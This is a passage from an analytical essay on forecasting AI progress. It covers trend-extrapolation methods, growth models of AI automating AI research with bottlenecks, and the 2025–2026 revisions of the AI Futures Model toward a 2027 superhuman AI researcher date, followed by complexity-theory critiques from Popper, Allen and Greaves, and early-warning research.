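(1 − ρʰ)(μ* − μ)

This error always has the same sign and approaches the full size of the shift as h grows. If ρ changes to ρ* instead, the error is (ρ*ʰ − ρʰ)(g − μ), where g is the latest growth rate. Growth is above its average about as often as below it, so these errors tend to cancel out.

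### Intercept correction

One simple remedy is intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the latest error to every future forecast. If the newest model is one doubling above the fitted line, each forecast moves up by one doubling.

Correcting the forecast by the latest error helps when the level has really shifted, but it also adds the latest measurement's noise to the forecast. Let s be the typical measurement error and c the size of the shift. Ignoring errors in the estimated line, the expected squared error is s² + c² without the correction and 2s² with it. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than a typical measurement error. Using the average of the last k errors instead lowers the 2s² to s²(1 + 1/k), but the correction then responds more slowly to a new shift.

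In the earlier comparison of forecasts for February 2026, starting the forecast from o3 instead of from the fitted line was an intercept correction. It halved the error but could not remove the rest, because it left the slope unchanged.

### Short and long windows

A forecaster can correct the slope by estimating it from recent data only, and the best length for the window depends on the size of the break. Suppose a measure has been growing by an average of 0.5 doublings a quarter for three years, and then the average rises to 1.0 for the latest four quarters. Individual quarters vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the forecaster averages the last w quarters, and w is at least four, the expected squared error in the estimated pace is

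0.6²/w + (d × (w − 4)/w)²

where d is the size of the change. The first term is noise and the second is squared bias from the old quarters. With fewer than four quarters there is only noise. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this sum, for a doubling of the pace (d = 0.5) and for a 40% rise (d = 0.2).

| Quarters averaged | Typical error if the pace doubled | Typical error if it rose by 40% |
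|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

When the pace has doubled, the best window is five quarters, one more than the new regime covers, because the extra quarter reduces noise by more than it adds bias. When the pace has risen by 40%, the full record gives the best forecast even though it mixes two regimes, so a forecaster who is sure that the pace changed can still do better by using all the data.

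These errors grow the further ahead we forecast. After the pace doubles, a forecast from the full record gives 2.5 doublings over the next year when the true average is 4, so it is too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. A forecast from the four-quarter window is right on average, but its typical error over the year is 1.2 doublings, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, not counting any new shocks.

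In practice nobody knows the date or size of the break, so a useful hedge is to average the forecasts from a short window and a long one. Giving equal weight to the four-quarter and 16-quarter estimates gives a typical error of 0.27 if the pace doubled, which is better than any single window. If the pace rose by 40%, the error is 0.21, which matches the best single window. Averaging partly offsets both the noise in the short-window estimate and the bias in the long-window one.

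Giving equal weight to Anthropic's old pace and METR's figure of 1.9 times that pace would predict about 1.45 years of old-pace progress in the next year. This is a reasonable default for someone with no view about what caused the acceleration. A forecaster who attributes it mainly to catching up should put more weight on the old pace, and one who agrees with METR about AI's role should put more on the new one. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident, and it warns that the pace could rise further.

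An average of past paces cannot predict a pace higher than any in the record, and a window of recent data cannot show when a new pace will end. Forecasting either change requires a model of what determines the pace.

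## Growth models in which AI speeds up AI research

Economists who study innovation treat progress as something that research produces, and AI forecasters have borrowed their equations. Many start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it tracks software efficiency, A. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. The model is

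growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose people do all the research and their number grows at a steady rate. The extra researchers speed up progress, while increasingly hard problems slow it down. These effects balance when λ times the growth rate of research effort, L, equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency, A. Software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r, which is how many times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A steady trend in software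 can therefore depend on an ever-growing research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 0.5 and a first doubling of one year.

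| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 71% | 3.3 years |

Full automation of research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. The mathematician I.J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Even when r is above 1, the acceleration can be gentle. At r = 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after ten doublings.

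The equation gives infinite growth in finite time for any r above 1 (after about 15 years at r = 1.2), but real software would run into physical limits first. The assumption that L rises in proportion to A could also be too cautious. Better software can produce more capable AI researchers as well as cheaper ones, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden raise the estimate of r in their model to allow for this.

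### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast some kind of software improved and how much research went into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys ways of doing this and gives estimates for computer vision, the amount of practice that trial-and-error learning requires, linear programming (a method of optimising under constraints) and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In general, doubling the research effort more than doubled performance, so r was above 1. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson used such evidence to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research.

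These fields are much narrower than the research ability of an AI system. The computer vision data cover only ten years and the trial-and-error data only four, and the survey reports serious problems with the methods. A high r for SAT solvers is weak evidence about software that has to choose research directions and detect its own mistakes. But a narrow field could also run out of good ideas sooner than a broad one, since there are only so many ways to improve a program that plays checkers. The narrow data therefore justify a wider range around r, but not necessarily a lower value.

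Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for AI by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research. They take both to be threefold a year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1, on the boundary. Another estimate they cite puts efficiency gains across the whole process of building a model at tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1. The growth rate of research is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research is now growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than 1 unless software progress has sped up too.

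### Experiments that need chips

AI could supply almost unlimited research labour and still have to wait for experiments. Economists model this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is now human and artificial labour, E is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed, with a = 0.5.

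| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort, and the feedback would soon fade even if r were well above 1. If σ is 1 or more, a fixed supply of chips slows the feedback without capping it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. One obstacle is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the models to stay useful. If a method that works in a small model also works in a large one, researchers can run thousands of small tests. But if they have to test near full size to learn much, research needs more compute with each generation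 of models.

Companies already spend most of their research compute on experiments. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024. This spending shows how valuable experiments are at current prices, but not how well researchers would cope without more of them. AI researchers with plenty of time could choose their experiments more carefully or, as AI Futures Project suggests, move to kinds of research that need less compute. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic. It argues that adding agents and compute to a problem leads to more repetition and waste, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

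Training compute could be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case they model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger runs.

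### Tasks left to people

People can also be the bottleneck. If AI does a share s of the work v times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − s) + s/v]

Speeding up 20% of the work a thousandfold makes the whole job only 25% faster. Speeding up 90% of it without limit makes the job at most ten times faster, and doing the same for 95% makes it at most 20 times faster. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up the job far more than automating the first few.

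The same limit applies to the parts of an AI system. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, low-level code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

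The best reason to doubt that people will remain a bottleneck is that they do a shrinking share of the work. Much of what remains depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These are Anthropic's own results, and they cover individual decisions rather than whole projects.

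In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Their model also includes economic feedback, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The economic feedback might therefore need little automation outside software, but the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated.

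### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to describe the path to full automation. The model first estimates how much training compute AGI would need, using comparisons with the human brain. It measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can reach the requirement with more chips, better software or both.

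The model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The user sets how much more effective compute AI needs to automate all the tasks than to automate the first 20%. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks and the research effort rises. That effort improves software, with diminishing returns, and better software raises effective compute again. If full automation needs only a little more effective compute than the first 20%, takeoff is fast.

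With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that updated versions give median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New measurements of the inputs moved the date by about a decade without any change to the equations.

### From inputs to dates in the AI Futures Model

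The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces the comparison with the brain with METR's time horizons. Its main inputs are forecasts of the leading company's compute and staff, the trend in time horizons, and estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves. At each step of a simulation, effective compute determines how good AI is at coding and research taste. Those skills, together with human staff and experiment compute, determine how fast software improves, and better software and more training compute raise effective compute for the next step. The main milestones are:

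- **Automated coder:** AI can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** AI also matches the taste of the best human researcher, so it can do all AI research without people.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is further above the best people, at virtually all cognitive tasks, than the best people are above the typical professional. The model requires a gap twice as large.

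The date of the automated coder depends mostly on the trend in time horizons and on the horizon the user thinks an automated coder requires. After that, faster coding helps less and less because experiment compute is limited, and better research taste drives most of the feedback. In the median case, improvements in taste can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the rest, progress can still continue as compute grows, so getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence takes anywhere from months to many years.

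With his preferred inputs, Lifland got a median arrival date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three.

Changes in the model's assumptions had already moved its dates by years. With Lifland's median inputs, the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. Giving less weight to early AI assistance added about two years. Revising parameters, expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and including experiment compute each added about one more.

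Part of the two years came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The earlier model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, progress stays faster only if research keeps growing faster. A single doubling gives a temporary boost, because research then reaches the harder problems sooner.

AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the inputs and the rest are guesses. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models by challenging their assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with outcomes. The frequent revisions in 2026 make that comparison possible.

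### The revisions of April and August 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the April revision, moved the forecasts earlier again after the December model had pushed them back. It estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo's settings gave an automated coder in 2034 if horizons grew exponentially at the older pace. A doubling time of about four months moved that date to 2030.

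By August, AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. The forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

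The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for the unusually large advance of Claude Mythos Preview. The 1.04 figure is the lower end of a METR study's results, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR thinks the study understated uplift because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

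The forecasters' overall dates moved only slightly earlier in August. Kokotajlo became more confident because his estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. They also estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

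### November 2026 and the move to 2027

Less than three months later, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which they all expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

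The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August simulations, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in total progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability gained each year. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms have to improve about 2.3 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. If research compute stays fixed and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour is right, that requires about 4.5 times as much labour.

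Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
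| Extending employees' own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

A small model by Davidson also implies a SAR in 2027, assuming software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration. Most of the methods in the table instead continue recent trends without any further speed-up from automation, and still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The move to 2027 therefore depends more on how fast progress already is and how close AI is to the target than on stronger feedback in the future.

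The February date comes from the few simulations that matched METR's estimate. In a typical one, AI research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026, and progress kept accelerating. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining simulations gave later dates, because matching both figures usually means slower growth than matching November's alone.

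Keeping only the simulations that match an estimate treats the estimate as certain, but METR's range for the total pace was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. If a report like METR's is five times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, the probability rises to 17%. If the report is 20 times as likely, the probability rises to 45%. A forecaster could reasonably go higher after concluding that the model behind the 4% was wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's structure and inputs but reached no firm conclusions.

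The blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that many forecasters were late to react, since METR's findings matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported about their own pace.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

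Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capability would keep accelerating if human staff, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in ECI points, and research and software efficiency in natural logarithms. The first quantity is their estimate of r, about 1. For the third, they assume that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute does. ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of log compute, so the condition holds if one ECI point adds more than 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15 to the logarithm of research effort, an increase of roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research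 about 15% more productive.

The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic's best model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8 and AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), so the feedback has a little over half the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker, but they also think the effect of each point is growing, so the average may understate the current effect.

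Their conclusion is fragile. At 9% a point, the feedback would already be self-sustaining if r were above 1.8, and the tenfold estimate of yearly efficiency gains implies an r of 2.1. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the economic feedback from revenue to chips, which they expect to be slower.

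Feedback that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If k is the product of the three quantities, and staff and compute keep growing at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that software eventually improves 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give k = 0.56 and a 2.3-fold speed-up. METR's assessment implies the same software speed-up, but the match is partly luck, because software takes time to reach the rate the equation predicts and the fourfold uplift is doubtful. AI could therefore be making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast while the feedback remains too weak to sustain itself.

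### Naam's objection and the disputed inputs

Naam argues that the feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make software progress only 11% to 25% faster. A k that low would also mean that AI had raised research productivity by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 since February 2025, rather than four. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and such reports have been too high before. A forecaster who distrusts them could reach a value of k close to Naam's without disputing anything else in the calculation.

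In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case on the gap between benchmarks and actual work at OpenAI and Google. He contrasts the companies' records with forecasts that by next year AI will do tasks that would take people years. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not published comparable records. Success rates on whole tasks also don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

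Both sides could be right about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Feedback requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could speed up its own development by becoming very good at optimising code and running experiments, while remaining unreliable at less clearly defined work. A SAR might then arrive well before AI that can automate all white-collar jobs, though Lifland and colleagues expect a shorter gap.

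Changing METR's estimate of the pace moves the SAR date less than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of September 2027 was about ten months away when they published it. Suppose it assumes a pace twice the old one. At 1.3 times the old pace, the same distance would take 15 months and end in February 2028. At three times, it would take under seven months and end in June 2027. The distance is harder to estimate, because there is no standard test of research taste. If AI were twice as far from the best human researchers as Lifland and colleagues assume, the date would move from September 2027 to July 2028.

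Progress after a SAR depends much more on r and the bottlenecks. With AI doing all the research and β = 0.5, an r of 2 and easily replaced experiments would shorten each doubling by 29%, while an r of 0.8 would lengthen it by 7%. Forecasters can't settle which case holds by collecting more capability scores. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and to run trials that give teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

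## The complexity critique and forecasts that change their own outcome

Growth models with feedback let AI change the pace of research, but they treat most human decisions as given. The AI Futures Model, for example, takes forecasts of a company's staff and computing power as inputs. But an impressive new AI system may lead investors to spend more or a government to restrict the next one. Critics who draw on complexity theory think forecasts that leave out such responses are unsound.

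A complex system, such as an ecosystem or a financial market, has many parts that respond to one another. In *Is Complex Another Word for Complicated?*, the political economist Ang (2026) contrasts it with a complicated object such as a toaster, whose parts don't adapt. She argues that social scientists often treat societies like toasters and look for the one cause that will produce the outcome they want. Her alternative, adaptive political economy, traces how institutions and markets change each other. In her account of China's growth, weak institutions helped build new markets, the markets encouraged stronger institutions, and those institutions then preserved the markets.

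The forum essay *Decision Engine for Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, applies this approach to AI. It objects to forecasting superintelligence by assuming that more compute and data will keep bringing predictable gains in capability. It also criticises economists at the Threshold 2030 conference for modelling rising unemployment as AI improved while paying less attention to how the economy might reorganise, for instance if displaced employees used AI to start very small businesses.

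The critique's main point is that capability depends on investment, regulation and public attitudes, which all respond to capability and to one another, so nobody can extend the trend in one while holding the others fixed. But investment grew throughout the period covered by METR's trend, so extending that trend in a straight line assumes only that companies and investors will keep responding as they have so far, not that investment will stay fixed.

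Supporters of the critique therefore need a reason to expect those responses to change. They offer three, often without separating them: small differences can grow until they determine the outcome, a system can shift suddenly when it crosses a threshold, and people can act on the forecast itself.

### Small differences and predictable totals

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecast that starts with a 1% error will be off by 50% after log₂(50) = 5.6 days. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds only log₂(10) = 3.3 days. Weather behaves roughly like this, which is why nobody can forecast a particular storm months ahead.

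Meteorologists can still predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, because the seasonal average depends on sunlight and not on the path of each storm. Many complex systems have predictable averages or totals. The pressure of a gas is steady although its molecules move chaotically, and a power company can forecast a city's demand for electricity without knowing when each person will boil a kettle.

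Totals are predictable when they combine many parts that vary independently. If each of N parts varies with standard deviation σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The table gives the typical variation of the average as a percentage of the variation of a single part.

| Correlation between parts | 10 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% |
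| 0.1 | 44% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |

As the number of independent parts grows, fluctuations in their average nearly vanish. But if the parts have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the average of a thousand is no steadier than the average of ten independent ones.

AI progress resembles the predictable cases in that it combines many separate improvements by thousands of researchers. But a handful of companies do most of the leading work, and they rely on similar chips, methods and investors, so a chip shortage would affect all of them at once. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) similarly argue that because many products rely on the same few models, a defect in one model can appear in all the products that use it. We should therefore expect AI trends to be steady in ordinary years but vulnerable to shocks that affect the whole industry.

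Some quantities in a system are also easier to predict than others. Suppose an urn contains one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The number of balls rises by one per draw, but the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the first few draws largely determine it. Similarly, forecasters might predict the overall pace of AI progress fairly well and still be unable to predict which company or method will lead.

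Kolt and colleagues find a similar contrast in language models. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add compute:

loss = c × (compute)^(−α)

If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, would be too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

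Complexity by itself therefore doesn't make forecasting impossible. Ang herself stresses that complex systems have hidden order and are not chaos. A critic of a particular AI trend has to show that the trend depends on a few early accidents or on shocks that affect every developer.

### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) argues that complexity would make AI progress slow, which is a different claim from calling it unpredictable. Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft, and Mark Greaves is a computer scientist. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to accelerate until human and machine intelligence merged around 2045, an event he called the Singularity. Kurzweil claimed that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the current rate (reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

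Allen and Greaves replied with what they called the complexity brake: understanding a natural system gets harder as scientists learn more about it, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarises the rest of their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045, because neuroscience was advancing too slowly for the first two and AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement.

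Developers have since made most of their progress by the third route, training language models on huge amounts of text without a detailed theory of how the brain works. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore held them back less than Allen and Greaves expected. Their deadline is still almost two decades away, but their argument looks much weaker than it did in 2011.

The brake could still apply to AI research itself. In the growth model that AI forecasters borrowed from Charles Jones, it corresponds to a high β, the exponent that sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Evidence from other fields suggests that this effect is common. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

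If research productivity halves every 13 years, progress can hold steady as long as research effort doubles over the same period, which takes growth of about 5.5% a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research grows threefold a year. AI's advantage is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because a field that advances faster would also use up its easy ideas faster. Still, the comparison shows why falling productivity alone isn't enough to forecast when AI will arrive. As AI Impacts points out, knowing only that progress is slow and there is far to go doesn't tell us whether AI will arrive by a given year.

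### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper went further and argued that nobody could predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* summarises his reasoning: the growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods. Popper defended the second premise by arguing that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already know it, so it would not be a future discovery.

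Mises Wire replies that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody can know it now, but that doesn't show how much of what people will know in 2050 is unknown today. People can also foresee a discovery in outline. In the early 20th century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it, and Kokotajlo anticipated chain of thought in 2021. Most trend forecasts require even less knowledge of future discoveries. Someone can predict that solar panels will be 10% cheaper next year without knowing which manufacturing improvement will lower the price.

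Popper's other argument is a stronger objection to AI forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). A scientist can derive a prophecy only by combining a conditional prediction with the knowledge that its condition will hold. Astronomers can do this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, while human society is none of these. Popper also insisted that a trend is not a law, since it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

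AI progress fails all three of Popper's tests, so any predicted date for AGI rests on the assumption that conditions such as investment will continue. Popper did not deny that trends exist or are useful in practice, and technology trends often persist for decades. His argument supports the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

Doubts about prediction apply equally to sceptics who predict a slowdown. Fisher and Severini distinguish sceptics who dispute the shape of the curve from those who reject long-range prediction altogether. Theodore Modis is in the first group. In the early 2000s he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake when he extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted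 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Thresholds and early warnings

Individual decisions can add up to a sudden shift. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. The same model can describe 100 firms deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. One adopts regardless, one adopts after seeing one other firm do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first firm triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and all 100 adopt. But if the second firm needs to see two adopters instead of one, nobody follows the first firm, and adoption stops at 1%.

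This change would barely show up in a survey of the firms' average willingness to adopt. However, the example is finely balanced, and the cascade would run to the end again if one more firm adopted for its own reasons. Thresholds make forecasts unreliable mainly when a system is close to one, so researchers have looked for signs that a threshold is near.

In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed such early-warning signals. Many systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. A simple model is

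xₜ₊₁ = q × xₜ + e

Here x is the distance from the system's normal state, e is a random shock with variance s², and q is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. The variance of x is s²/(1 − q²), so slower recovery also produces larger swings.

| q | Periods to recover halfway | Variance of x (in units of s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
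| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Researchers watch for a rise in q and in the variance. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

The signals can also give false alarms and miss real shifts. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that could collapse purely by chance, with no approaching tipping point. When they looked only at the populations that had collapsed, they often found apparent warnings anyway. Many studies of past collapses choose their cases in this way, so they can make the signals look more dependable than they are. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of work on the climate and other systems, reports that conventional signals often miss shifts that occur when change comes too fast for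 a system to adapt. Rapid AI progress could cause this kind of shift in labour markets or government.

False alarms matter most when real shifts are rare. Suppose that 5% of years come just before a shift, and that a signal appears in 70% of those years and in 20% of all others. Then only about 16% of signals come just before a shift (0.035/0.225).

AI capability data are far too sparse for these methods. With n measurements, the standard error of q is about √((1 − q²)/n). Suppose q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with 20 measurements before the rise and 20 after. The estimated difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.24, so a forecaster could not distinguish the rise from noise. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the forecaster would need about 50 measurements in each period. If each measurement comes from a new leading model and one appears every three months, collecting all 100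 would take 25 years.

The signals are also unsuited in principle to AI capability, because they describe departures from a normal state, which AI capability doesn't have. A forecaster could study departures from a fitted trend instead, but the warning would then depend on the choice of curve. The methods work better for systems that have daily observations and some kind of balance, such as prices for rented chips or the number of job advertisements in a profession.

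### Simulating the people and firms

Agent-based models are the complexity critics' main alternative to curves. The modeller gives each simulated person, firm or government a set of rules and lets them interact. A model of AI development might contain ten companies, their investors and several governments. Each month the companies would set their budgets after seeing their rivals' releases, investors would react to revenue, and governments would react to accidents. The modeller runs the simulation thousands of times, then changes a rule and compares the results.

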